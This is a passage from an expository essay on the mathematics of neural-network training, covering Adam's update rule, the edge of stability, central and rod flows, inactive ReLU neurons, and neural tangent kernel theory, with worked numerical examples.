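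Two almost identical datasets can have very different best weights. Lee and colleagues point out that their theorem concerns the weights, not the function the network computes. They prove the same result for linear programs, which contain no ReLUs and which few people would call inexplicable. The obstacle disappears if the data are exact fractions, as numbers stored in a computer are, because the case-by-case search then works for this network too.

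### Networks that are too small to be stable

Another impossibility theorem is about the function. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, consider tasks in which a ReLU network must answer yes or no for each point in a square or a higher-dimensional cube. They construct an infinite family of such tasks, each with its own probability distributions for the data, and fix the architecture in advance. If there are enough examples relative to the size of the network, the following holds with high probability:

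- Some network with this architecture minimises the loss and classifies every training and test example correctly.
- Every network with this architecture, however anyone trains it, goes wrong close to some of the examples. A tiny change to at most two of the input numbers is enough.
- A network with a different architecture classifies all the examples correctly and is stable in a small neighbourhood around each.

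The number of examples required depends on the product of (neurons + 1) over the hidden layers. This product is also an upper limit on how many straight pieces the network's output can have along any line through the inputs. The result may therefore hold simply because the correct answer alternates more often than the network's output can bend.

The theorem covers all possible weights, so the training method is not to blame. It also applies only to the constructed tasks, and does not show that a network for classifying photographs must be unstable. For those tasks, it is itself an a priori explanation, because Bastounis and colleagues derive the network's weakness without running it. (They also prove that for some training problems, networks with nearly the lowest loss exist but no randomised algorithm can find one with a probability above one half.)

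### Neurons that never switch on

Training often misses the best weights simply because some neurons start out inactive and stay that way, as one did in the previous section. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2025) proves a general theorem about this problem in ReLU networks.

If a neuron in the first hidden layer is inactive for every possible input, all the gradients for its weights are zero. Stochastic gradient descent, which is gradient descent on small random batches of examples, therefore does not change these weights, whatever the learning rate. The same is true of Adam and seven other optimisers covered by a theorem of Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, because their updates are computed from gradients that have all been zero. They then prove that a network with at least three such neurons cannot reach the lowest loss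 possible for its architecture, provided that this lowest loss is above zero.

We can work out how common such neurons are in a simple case with one input between 0 and 1, where each neuron's weight w and constant b are drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero. A neuron is inactive for every input if b and w + b are both negative, which has a probability of 3/8. With ten neurons, the chance that at least three are inactive is 79%, and with twenty it is over 99%. In the theorem, too, the probability of failure approaches one at least exponentially fast as the first hidden layer gets wider. It also approaches one as the number of layers increases.

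A wide enough network can fit any fixed set of examples with different inputs, so the number of examples has to grow with the network to meet the condition on the lowest loss. The mechanism also stops working if the constants all start at zero instead of at random values and the inputs lie on both sides of zero, because practically every first-layer neuron is then active for some input.

In *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025) consider the average loss over all the data a network might meet, not just the training examples. They prove that training has some chance of failing in every fully connected ReLU network with at least one hidden layer, unless the best prediction is the same for every input. The theorem gives the size of that chance only for networks that are very deep compared with their width, where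 it approaches one.

In such networks, a whole layer may be inactive. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The neurons in later layers receive only zeros and positive numbers, so a neuron is certainly inactive if its two weights and its constant are all negative. There is a 1/64 chance that this happens to both neurons in a layer, and about a 96% chance that it happens in at least one of 200 such layers. If it does, the network gives the same output for every input, and training cannot change that.

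Both papers stress that training may still reach weights nearly as good as the best. The theorems rule out one explanation of why training works, that it finds the global minimum. They also count against a strong reading of premise 3, since they are mathematical results about training with ReLU and Adam that follow from the specification.

### Learning rates at the edge of failure

Unlike gradient flow, gradient descent takes separate steps, which can overshoot. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, work out exactly when this ruins training for a family of problems that includes the two-weight network without an activation function. For almost all starting weights, training on the loss ½(w₁w₂ − s)² succeeds if the learning rate is below

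η* = min{ 1/|s|, 8/(S + √(S² − 16s(w₁w₂ − s))) }, where S = w₁² + w₂²

and fails if it is above. With a target of s = 1 and starting weights of 3 and 1, η* is about 0.438. A learning rate of 0.4 leads to a solution, whereas with 0.5 the weights are 12 and −12 after three steps and continue to grow.

Close to this limit, training is chaotic. Arbitrarily close to any starting point on the edge of the region that converges, some starting weights lead to a balanced solution such as (1, 1), others to one enormous weight and one tiny one, and others to (0, 0), where the network has learned nothing. Knowing the starting weights more precisely does not help predict the outcome. Yet every solution with w₁w₂ = 1 computes the same function, f(x) = x, so much of this unpredictability makes no difference to what the network does.

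In this example the edge is a smooth curve, but it becomes a fractal, a shape with fine detail at every magnification, when Liang and Montúfar add a common penalty for large weights. Sohl-Dickstein (2024) had already found such shapes by experiment in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*. He repeatedly trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 272 weights, varying each layer's learning rate separately, and coloured a map of the two rates according to whether training converged. He then doubled the magnification of the boundary about fifty times, and new detail kept appearing until he reached the limit of the computer's numerical precision.

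The boundary was fractal with tanh, with ReLU and with no activation function, even with a single training example. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) shows that adding a cosine ripple to a simple loss function can also produce a fractal boundary, once the ripple is strong enough to make the loss non-convex (no longer a single bowl). So fractal boundaries don't require ReLU or Adam, though they can occur with either. Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, used Adam to train a small language model with 95,973 weights on Shakespeare and also found a fractal-like boundary.

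Some training runs are predictable even when the boundary is fractal. Torkamandi's map has a stable region where training converges, surrounded by the complicated border. Sohl-Dickstein notes that parts of the boundary must be smooth, because training only the output layer amounts to linear regression, which has a closed-form solution. But he adds that the best settings usually lie near the edge of instability, so the border matters in practice.

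### How quickly similar runs separate

Researchers can also measure sensitivity away from the border by training two nearly identical networks and tracking the distance between their weights. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) defines a Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which the networks initially separate. A positive value is a sign of local chaos. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) measures this exponent at different learning rates, including in a network with only 83 weights.

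Training is slow if the learning rate is very low and unstable if it is very high. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that networks learned fastest at an intermediate rate, and that almost all starting points were sensitive to small changes at that rate. When training is efficient, the weights may therefore also be unpredictable.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how small a change can affect the outcome of training a standard image classifier. They made two copies of a network, altered one slightly, and trained both on the same examples in the same order, with every other random choice identical. Altering a single weight at the start was enough to make the copies reach different solutions. They checked this by measuring the loss along a straight line between the two sets of final weights, and found that it rose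 on the way. Reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other did not remove this rise, so the copies had probably not learned the same solution with the neurons in a different order.

The same changes had much less effect when made after only 0.5% of the training. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar turning point. Tiny changes before that point made the final networks disagree noticeably, but later ones mattered far less. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially over training, as it would in a textbook chaotic system. Kwok and colleagues found that training was less stable with Adam than with stochastic gradient descent, and more stable with a wider, shallower network and a more gradual increase in the learning rate at the start.

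A new random seed changes all the starting weights and usually the order of the examples, a far larger disturbance than altering one weight. Rounding differences are far smaller, but hardware that adds numbers in a varying order introduces them from the first step, when training is most sensitive. Two runs with the same seed can therefore presumably end up with different weights too.

### Whether an explanation needs the exact weights

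People who hope for an a priori theory can reply that it doesn't need to predict every weight. The hardness results are about contrived datasets and perfect optima, whereas training uses ordinary data and doesn't need a perfect optimum. The sensitivity results are about individual runs, and Kwok and colleagues' diverging copies still reached similar accuracy. A theory might predict that accuracy, or other regularities across seeds, without predicting where any one run ends. The rule that replaces x with 4x(1 − x) already showed that overall regularities can be predictable when individual runs are not.

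The reply works for questions about what runs have in common, but not for predicting, before training, whether one particular network will mistake a certain photograph of a cat for a dog. Networks that are equally accurate overall can make different mistakes, and an approximate calculation from the specification is likely to introduce errors larger than a change to a single weight. If those errors arise early in training, the calculation may arrive at a different network from the one training produces. To find out how the real network will classify the photograph, we would probably have to reproduce the run exactly or work from the weights after training.

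## What Adam's dependence on past gradients changes

According to Premise 3, optimisers with memory rule out an analytic description of training. The usual example is Adam (adaptive moment estimation), which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014.

### Adam's equations

Adam stores two running averages for every weight. One, m, averages the weight's recent gradients, and the other, v, averages their squares. (This v has nothing to do with the output weights of the seven-number network.) If the gradient for a weight w at step t is g, Adam makes three updates:

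m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η·m̂/(√v̂ + ε), where m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ)

η is the learning rate, and β₁ and β₂ control how quickly the influence of past gradients decays. At the usual settings of 0.9 and 0.999, a gradient's contribution to m halves about every 7 steps, while the contribution of its square to v halves about every 700.

Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. After one step, m is a tenth of the gradient, and dividing it by 1 − 0.9 restores the full value. This bias correction matters less as t grows. The constant ε, typically 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero.

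Dividing by √v̂ makes step sizes more similar across weights. A weight whose gradients are usually around 100 moves about as fast as one whose gradients are usually around 0.01, whereas under gradient descent it would move ten thousand times as fast.

### The same gradients in a different order

Suppose a weight receives a gradient of 1 and then one of 0.1, or the same two in reverse. With the usual settings and ε ignored, Adam moves the weight as follows, in multiples of the learning rate:

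| | 1, then 0.1 | 0.1, then 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 1 | 1 |
| m̂ at the second step | 0.526 | 0.574 |
| √v̂ at the second step | 0.710 | 0.711 |
| Second step (m̂ divided by √v̂) | 0.741 | 0.807 |
| Total movement | 1.74 | 1.81 |

With gradients of 1 and 0.1, gradient descent would move the weight by a total of 1.1 learning rates in either order. Adam's first step is a full learning rate whichever gradient comes first, because m̂ and √v̂ both equal the size of that gradient. Adam's total depends on the order because the first gradient's contribution has shrunk a little by the second step, more in m than in v.

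### Past gradients as part of the present state

Training can still be deterministic even though it depends on the order of past gradients. Given the same batch of data, two networks with identical weights can take different next steps under Adam only if their running averages or step counts differ. If we include these numbers in the state, the next step depends only on the current state and the next batch.

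Physicists do the same when they describe a planet by its velocity as well as its position. Today's position alone is not enough to predict tomorrow's, because the planet could be moving in any direction. Yesterday's position would help, but that does not mean gravity depends on the past. Once the description includes velocity, physicists can use the laws of motion to predict the planet's path from its present state alone.

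For Adam, a full description of the training state has three numbers per weight plus one step count, so the network with seven weights needs 22 numbers instead of seven. Any two training histories that lead to the same 22 numbers will continue identically if the remaining data are the same.

The earlier toy model with a single weight had an exact formula even though its result depended on the order of the data. An optimiser with memory can have one too. Momentum, for example, keeps m but not v, and moves each weight by −ηm. Suppose we use it to minimise the loss ½w², starting from w = 1 and m = 0, with β₁ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.15. After t steps, the weight is exactly

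w = (12·0.8ᵗ − 5·0.625ᵗ)/7

This gives 0.925 after one step and about 0.818 after two, as the update rule does.

Adam is harder to analyse because it divides by √v̂. Momentum on a quadratic loss such as ½w² only adds terms and multiplies them by constants, which is why its formula is simple. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) points out that adaptive methods do not reduce to such linear rules even on a quadratic loss. This is an obstacle to an exact solution, but it does not prove that one is impossible. There seems to be no counterpart of Park's theorem for Adam.

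### When every step has the same size

Adam is simpler than gradient descent when a weight's gradient has barely changed for a long time. In that case, m̂ is close to g and √v̂ is close to the size of g. Their ratio is close to 1 or −1, so the weight moves downhill by about one learning rate. This approximates a rule called sign descent. According to Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, Lukas Balles and Philipp Hennig proposed in 2018 that Adam is best seen as a variant of sign descent.

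We can solve the two-weight network f(x) = w₂·w₁·x for this limit. Let both weights start at 0.1 and let the target be 1 at x = 1. Both gradients push upwards until the network reaches the target, so after t steps each weight is 0.1 + ηt and the output is

(0.1 + ηt)²

With a learning rate of 0.00001, the output gets close to 1 after about 90,000 steps. Sign descent ignores the size of the gradient, so this network no longer has the slow start it had under gradient flow.

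Sign descent approximates Adam well only if the gradients change little over the thousand or so steps that v averages. At a learning rate of 0.001, the two weights would cover the whole distance in that time, so the approximation would be poor.

Adam's step is also close to the full learning rate only when the gradients have little noise. Suppose a weight's gradients vary randomly with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If both running averages cover many steps, the average gradient m̂ is roughly μ and the average squared gradient v̂ is roughly μ² + σ². The step is then smaller than the learning rate by a factor of √(1 + σ²/μ²). When the noise is three times as large as the average gradient, the step is a little under a third of the learning rate.

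### A different destination

Adam can also reach different final weights from gradient flow. If the two weights start at 1 and 0.1, gradient flow keeps w₁² − w₂² constant and ends at about 1.27 and 0.79. Sign descent keeps w₁ − w₂ constant and ends at about 1.55 and 0.65. Both pairs multiply to 1, so the two networks compute the same function.

In other problems, the function differs too. Take a classifier with two weights that computes w₁x + w₂y and answers "yes" if the result is positive. The training data are the point (2, 1), which should get a "yes", and its mirror image (−2, −1), which should get a "no". These data are separable, meaning that a straight boundary can divide them correctly. With the usual classification loss, the weights grow without limit because larger scores always lower the loss. The classifier's answers depend only on the ratio of the weights.

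By symmetry, both examples push the weights in the direction (2, 1), so gradient descent from zero keeps w₁ at twice w₂. Under Adam with ε = 0, m̂ and √v̂ for the first weight are both twice those for the second. The factor of 2 cancels when Adam divides m̂ by √v̂, so the two weights stay equal. For the new point (1, −1.5), gradient descent's classifier computes a positive multiple of 2 − 1.5 and outputs "yes", while Adam's computes a positive multiple of 1 − 1.5 and outputs "no".

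Each result follows from a general theorem. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on separable data approaches the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest training example. In 2024, Chenyang Zhang, Difan Zou and Yuan Cao proved that Adam with ε = 0 also maximises a margin, but with distance measured as the sum of the distances moved along each axis. In the example, the straight-line margin is 2.24 for gradient descent and 2.12 for Adam, while the margin measured along the axes is 2.5 for gradient descent and 3 for Adam.

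The small constant ε that Adam adds to √v̂ can change this conclusion. As the loss approaches zero, so do the gradients, and √v̂ eventually falls below any fixed ε. Adam then divides every weight's average gradient by nearly the same number, so it behaves like gradient descent with momentum. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, leads to a maximum-margin solution, as gradient descent does. With ε at 10⁻⁸, a real training run would normally stop long before this change of direction mattered.

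These results are a priori in the strict sense because they follow from the specification. They do not cover data that no straight boundary can separate, and the theorem for Adam assumes that every step uses the whole dataset.

### Differential equations for Adam

Adam has a counterpart of gradient flow, in which each running average gets an equation of its own. If we measure time in steps and leave out bias correction, a simple version is

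w′ = −ηm/(√v + ε)

m′ = (1 − β₁)(g − m)

v′ = (1 − β₂)(g² − v)

Each average moves towards the current gradient, or its square, at a speed set by its β. The equations contain no terms from earlier times. Anas Barakat and Pascal Bianchi proposed a model of this general kind in 2018, and André Belotto da Silva and Maxime Gazeau published another in 2020.

If the learning rate goes to zero while β₁ and β₂ stay fixed, the weights hardly move during the period covered by Adam's averages of past gradients. The gradient is therefore nearly constant, and Adam turns into sign descent. To keep the effect of past gradients, we have to bring β₁ and β₂ closer to 1 as the learning rate shrinks.

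Another method removes the memory and corrects for its absence. *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss* replaces all past weights in the update with the current ones and then adds a correction term. Momentum shows how this works. With β₁ = 0.9, the gradients in m are nine steps old on average. Nine steps ago, the weights were higher up the slope by about 9η times the gradient. To a first approximation, momentum therefore acts like gradient descent on a slightly different loss,

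L + (9η/2)·‖∇L‖²

where ‖∇L‖² is the sum of the squared gradients. The extra term steers training away from steep places. For AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights a little at each step, the paper finds that memory has the opposite effect. Either way, the approximation turns a dependence on the past into a property of the present weights, which is what premise 3 implies nobody can do. It works only while the weights move smoothly, however, and training often stops being smooth.

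### Training on random batches

In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the gradient is noisy. Theorists can model this with a stochastic differential equation, which adds a random term to an ordinary differential equation and gives a distribution of possible training paths. Sadhika Malladi and colleagues derived such an equation for Adam in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022), for the case where noise dominates the gradient.

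Their equation leads to a rule for adjusting the learning rate when the batch size changes. Making batches four times as large halves the noise in the gradient. If noise dominates, √v̂ halves as well, and each step makes twice as much progress at the same learning rate. But one pass through the data now contains only a quarter as many steps, so the learning rate must double to make the same progress per pass. In general, it should grow with the square root of the batch size. Under plain gradient descent on batches, which doesn't divide the step by the noise, it should grow in direct proportion to the batch size.

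The running averages must also cover the same number of examples as before, so 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ must quadruple. This changes β₁ from 0.9 to 0.6 and β₂ from 0.999 to 0.996. In this case, engineers can use a mathematical description of Adam to make useful predictions about settings they have not tried, though not to predict where any particular run will end.

### Very wide networks

Greg Yang and Etai Littwin (2023) showed in *Tensor Programs IVb* that a different kind of limit, in which the number of neurons per layer grows without bound, still exists when Adam uses past gradients. A very wide network's output depends on averages over so many neurons that random differences between them cancel out. Their result applies to Adam because it covers any rule that computes a weight's step from that weight's own present and past gradients.

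In this theory, Adam has two main types of infinite-width limit, as gradient descent does. In one, the neurons hardly change and the network behaves like a model with fixed features. In the other, the neurons learn new features. The first type is more complicated for Adam than for gradient descent, because doubling a gradient does not double Adam's step. The theory holds the number of training steps fixed while the width grows, so it describes networks that are wide compared with the length of their training and is of little use for a network with two hidden neurons.

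### The edge of stability

The smooth equations above all break down in a common situation, which is easiest to see with gradient descent. On the loss ½Sx², where S is the curvature and η is the learning rate, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If η is 0.1 and S is 19, this factor is −0.9, so x crosses the minimum at every step in shrinking swings. If S is 21, the factor is −1.1 and the swings grow without limit. The threshold is S = 2/η, which is 20 in this case.

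The loss curves by different amounts in different directions in weight space, and researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that the sharpness tends to rise during training with gradient descent until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate. It then stays close to that value, while the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over the long run. They named this the edge of stability. Simon and colleagues count it among the simple empirical laws of deep learning, which they compare with physical laws such as Boyle's and Ohm's.

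A loss with two variables shows why training doesn't diverge. Let the loss be ½yx², a valley whose curvature y can change along its length. The slope in the x direction is yx, which produces the swings. The slope in the y direction is ½x², so gradient descent lowers y whenever x is not zero, and does so faster when the swings are large.

Suppose we start at x = 1 and y = 21 with a learning rate of 0.1. Over ten steps, the swings in x grow from 1 to about 1.8 while y falls to 19.9. Since y is now below 20, the swings begin to shrink. Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee showed in 2023 that the same feedback occurs in general losses. Large swings along the sharpest direction push the weights towards places where the sharpness is lower.

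The value 2/η follows from a short calculation, but the claim that a network's sharpness rises to it is based on observation. Nobody has yet explained why the sharpness tends to increase.

### Adam's version of the edge

Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues asked whether something similar holds for Adam. Adam divides by √v̂, which gives each weight its own step size. The relevant quantity is therefore the preconditioned sharpness, which is the sharpness after rescaling every weight to account for these step sizes. For a single weight, it is the curvature divided by √v̂.

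Momentum also raises the curvature threshold. At the threshold, the weight swings between x and −x without growing or shrinking, so its gradient changes sign at every step. These alternating gradients mostly cancel in the running average, which keeps only (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) of their size, or 1/19 when β₁ = 0.9. The threshold is therefore 19 times as high, at 38/η instead of 2/η.

This calculation holds v fixed, but Adam changes v during training. The researchers therefore tested the prediction by training a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using all the images at every step. At each learning rate, and for several values of β₁ and β₂, the preconditioned sharpness rose to the predicted threshold and stayed there. The same happened with other image networks and with eight other adaptive methods, each with its own threshold. At extremely small learning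 rates, however, the preconditioned sharpness sometimes levelled off before reaching the threshold.

Unlike gradient descent, Adam can become stable again at the edge without a fall in sharpness. When the swings grow, so do the squared gradients, which raises v and shrinks the steps. In these experiments the ordinary sharpness often kept rising, and at equal training speed Adam reached sharper solutions than momentum did.

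Adam can also make training unstable, because as gradients shrink, v, the running average of their squares, falls and the steps grow. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) attributes sudden jumps in the loss to this mechanism and reports that, in a one-dimensional test, the stability condition accurately predicts when they occur.

### Following the average path

At the edge of stability, the optimiser's exact path is often chaotic, particularly when several directions oscillate together. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes the path's moving average, using a differential equation called a central flow.

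In the valley example, suppose that something else in the loss raises y by ηr at every step, as training tends to raise the sharpness of a real network. Swings of size x lower y by ½ηx². The two effects balance, and y stays at 2/η, only if the average of x² is 2r. We can therefore calculate the typical size of the swings, and their lasting effect on the weights, without following any individual swing.

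For a network with one oscillating direction, the central flow is

w′ = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness, and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness at 2/η. When the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the equation becomes ordinary gradient flow. A more general version handles any number of oscillating directions.

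Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested central flows for gradient descent and RMSProp on six architectures, including a small transformer. They trained the image networks on part of CIFAR-10 and the others to sort sequences. The flows generally stayed close to the real weights, much closer than the equation that leaves out oscillations. They also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillations. The flows were less accurate at high learning rates, and usually less accurate with cross-entropy loss.

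The flow also became less accurate as the researchers gradually changed a network's activation function from GELU to ReLU. The flow depends on how curvature varies, and ReLU's corner has no well-defined curvature. So ReLU makes this kind of account harder, even though it simplifies the conserved quantities of gradient flow.

They also note that for RMSProp, no closed-form function of the current weights gives v, because many values of v could keep training stable and the actual value depends on the training history. Yet once training had been at the edge for a while, v usually came close to a single value that the current weights determine. For example, with a single weight w and the loss ½w², RMSProp eventually moves w back and forth between η/2 and −η/2, with v equal to η²/4, whatever the starting point and the value of β₂.

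### Adding the momentum back

RMSProp keeps only one of Adam's two running averages. In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) derived a central flow for Adam that includes both. They also improved a second model, rod flow, which treats two consecutive positions as the ends of a rod and follows the rod's midpoint and length. The earlier version, from their paper *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), could not follow training as it entered the edge of stability, and on one of the test networks they demonstrated it only up to β₁ = 0.8.

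They tested both models with bias correction and Adam's usual settings of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The three networks had between about 31,000 and 157,000 weights and were trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. On two of them, the new models stayed 20 to 30 times closer to Adam's actual path than the smooth equations without oscillations, and on the third about six times closer. The central flow held the preconditioned sharpness at 38/η, while the value under Adam itself fluctuated within a few per cent of that.

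The match is impressive, but the models do not yet predict training from the specification alone. Regis and Chewi started them from the weights of the real run, 500 to 1,000 steps before it reached the edge, and followed them for at most 3,000 steps afterwards. Neither model comes with a proof that it stays close to Adam, and solving the equations takes more computation than training the network. However, people can read the equations to see what the oscillations do, which is hard to learn from a list of weights.

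Rod flow also needed a correction for the computer's rounding errors, which a theory derived from the learning rule alone would miss. In the calm phase before the edge, rod flow's oscillation shrinks almost to nothing and takes a long time to grow back. In the real run, rounding errors of around 10⁻⁸ keep a small oscillation going, so it grows back sooner. Regis and Chewi had to set a minimum size for the oscillation to get the timing right.

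### The missing case

Both central flow and rod flow assume that every step uses the whole dataset, but engineers almost always train on random batches. Some of the full-dataset behaviour also appears with batches. When Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues trained a large image classifier with Adam on batches, the preconditioned sharpness stayed below the full-dataset threshold and came close to it with the largest batches. It settled lower with smaller batches, and they had no formula for how much lower.

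Malladi's stochastic equation, by contrast, includes the noise but not the edge of stability. Cohen, Damian and colleagues point out that such equations become smooth as the batch grows to include the whole dataset, and smooth equations fail at the edge. The stochastic equations therefore cannot be accurate at every batch size and learning rate. No account yet covers both the noise and the oscillations for Adam on realistic networks.

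The gap is wider for newer optimisers such as Muon, which updates the weights between two layers together as a matrix instead of adjusting each weight separately. Without its memory of past gradients, Muon is a form of non-Euclidean gradient descent. Regis and Chewi cite work from 2026 that found an edge of stability in that family, but they leave central flows for optimisers unlike Adam to future research.

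With random batches, there may be no single smooth path for the weights to oscillate around. Cohen, Damian and colleagues suggest that a differential equation might still predict the loss curve or the network's outputs, even if it could not predict the weights.

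## What can be calculated before training

Most of the obstacles so far concern individual weights or runs. Averages over many neurons are often easier to predict, and they get easier as the network grows. Theorists have used such averages to calculate, before training, what some nonlinear networks will learn.

### Expanding a network in its weights

If the weights change only slightly, the output changes almost in proportion to them, just as a short piece of a smooth curve is almost straight:

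new output ≈ old output + Σ (slope × change in weight)

Each slope is the rate at which the output changes with one weight, and the sum runs over all the weights. The approximation is linear in the weights but can be nonlinear in the input, because the activation functions affect the slopes.

In the seven-number network, the slopes at x = 2 are 4 for w₁, 2 for b₁, −6 for w₂, −3 for b₂, 2 for v₁, 1 for v₂ and 1 for c. Gradient descent lowers each weight by the learning rate times the error times the slope. The output therefore falls by the learning rate times the error times the sum of the squared slopes. That sum is 71, so with a learning rate of 0.01 and an error of 0.5, the output should fall by 0.355, from 1.5 to 1.145. The full calculation in the first section gave the same answer to three decimal places.

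The same step changes the output at inputs the network was not trained on. At x = 0.5, only the first neuron is active, and the slopes are 1 for w₁, 2 for b₁, 0.5 for v₁, 1 for c and zero for the rest. Multiplying each by the matching slope at x = 2 and adding the products gives 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10. The output at x = 0.5 should therefore fall by 0.01·0.5·10 = 0.05, from 1.5 to 1.45. The exact result is 1.4502.

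For any two inputs x and x′, this sum of products is the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′). It measures how strongly training on one input changes the output at the other.

If the slopes stayed the same throughout training, gradient flow on the squared error would have an explicit solution:

f(x, t) = f₀(x) + k(x)K⁻¹(I − e^(−Kt))(y − f₀)

K is now the table of kernel values for every pair of training examples, and k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each example. The targets are y, the network's initial outputs on the examples are f₀, and I is the identity matrix. Everything on the right-hand side is known once the initial weights are. This is linear regression again, with the slopes in place of the original inputs.

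In a small network, however, the slopes usually change. For the two-weight network f(x) = w₂·w₁·x, the kernel at x = 1 is w₁² + w₂². If both weights start at 0.1 and the target is 1, the kernel grows from 0.02 to 2 during training. The fixed-kernel formula predicts an output of 0.09 at t = 4, but the true output is 0.97.

### Why width makes the formula accurate

Now take a network with n hidden neurons:

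f(x) = (1/√n)·Σ vᵢ·ReLU(wᵢ·x)

where wᵢ·x is the weighted sum of the inputs to neuron i. All the weights start as random draws from the standard bell curve. Since the n terms have random signs, their sum is typically about √n in size, and dividing by √n keeps the initial output moderate.

The kernel of this network is an average over its n neurons. As n grows, the average settles on a fixed value that no longer depends on the random seed. For ReLU, we can work out this value exactly. If two inputs have length 1 and the angle between them is φ (in radians),

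K = (sin φ + 2(π − φ)·cos φ)/(2π)

This is 1 for identical inputs, 0.47 at 60 degrees, 0.16 at a right angle and 0 for opposite inputs.

Width also keeps the kernel nearly constant during training. In a layer of n hidden neurons, each neuron's effect on the output is scaled by about 1/√n. If all n neurons move by about 1/√n in a helpful direction, the output changes by about n·(1/√n)·(1/√n) = 1. With a million hidden neurons, each weight only has to move by about a thousandth, so the slopes stay almost the same.

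We can predict the result of training a very wide ReLU network on a single example with a target of 1. Averaged over random seeds, the trained network will output 1 for that example, 0.47 for an input at 60 degrees to it and 0.16 for an input at a right angle to it. We calculate these numbers from the specification, without running or training a network.

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, introduced the kernel and proved that it stays constant during training in the infinite-width limit. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent* (2019), by Lee, Xiao and colleagues, bounded the error of the linear approximation for networks of finite width. If the dataset is fixed and the learning rate is below a threshold, then with probability close to one, the real network and its linear approximation differ by at most about 1/√n throughout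 training, where n is the network's width.

In tests on 100 real networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 tanh neurons, the average and spread of the outputs followed the formula's predictions throughout training. The formula also matched the paths of individual weights in a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, trained on 256 photographs to tell horses from planes.

The prediction was more accurate when Lee and colleagues calculated the kernel from the network's actual initial weights instead of using the infinite-width value. Knowing the seed therefore helps, but the rule for drawing the weights is enough for a rougher prediction. The error fell as the networks got wider, but rose as the dataset got larger.

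### The cost of a fixed kernel

This simplicity limits what a network can learn. If its hidden neurons barely change, it can only learn new ways of combining the random features it started with. A feature is a property of the input that neurons respond to, such as an edge at a certain angle in a photograph.

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) named this behaviour "lazy training" and showed that it comes from the scale of the output, not from width as such. Even a network with two weights can be lazy if its output has a large enough multiplier. Suppose f(x) = α(w₁w₂ − 1)x is trained towards a target of 1 at x = 1, with both weights starting at 1 so that the initial output is zero. If the multiplier α is 1, each weight grows to 1.41 and the kernel doubles. If α is 100, each weight grows only to 1.005 and the kernel changes by 1%.

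To find out whether laziness explains the success of ordinary networks, Chizat and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 both normally and with a multiplier of ten million. These were the results on test images:

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, normal training | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet, lazy | 56.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, normal training | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy | 61.7% |
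| An older method with random features | 84.2% |

The lazy networks did worse than even a method that never learns features. Part of the gap has another cause, because the lazy networks also classified only 55% to 61% of their training images correctly. Chizat and colleagues attribute this low accuracy to badly conditioned equations, which make learning extremely slow in some directions. They mention a specially designed lazy network that reached 77.4%.

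Lee and colleagues had concluded that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" may be in the lazy regime. They had found good agreement for a wide residual network trained on all of CIFAR-10. Chizat and colleagues accept that sufficiently wide networks with standard initial weights become lazy, but argue that the networks that perform well are far from that limit. Their accuracy figures support this for image classifiers. The kernel formula is therefore a true account of some nonlinear networks, but not of the ones that engineers most want to understand. (According to Simon and colleagues, recent evidence suggests that fine-tuning a language model, which means training it a little further for a particular task, is close to lazy.)

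### A limit in which features change

Dividing the output by the width n instead of √n gives a different limit. Each neuron then has so little influence that its weights must change noticeably, however wide the network is, to change the output by 1. The learning rate has to rise with the width for the weights to change this much.

The hidden neurons' weights then change during training, but we do not need to track each neuron individually. Each neuron's change depends on its own weights and the network's current errors, and the errors depend only on the average over all neurons. We therefore need to know only the density of neurons, meaning the proportion with each combination of weights. Several groups showed in 2018 that, for networks with one hidden layer, this density follows a partial differential equation. Others later extended the limit to deeper networks.

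| | Output divided by √n | Output divided by n |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of each weight | About 1/√n | Noticeable at any width |
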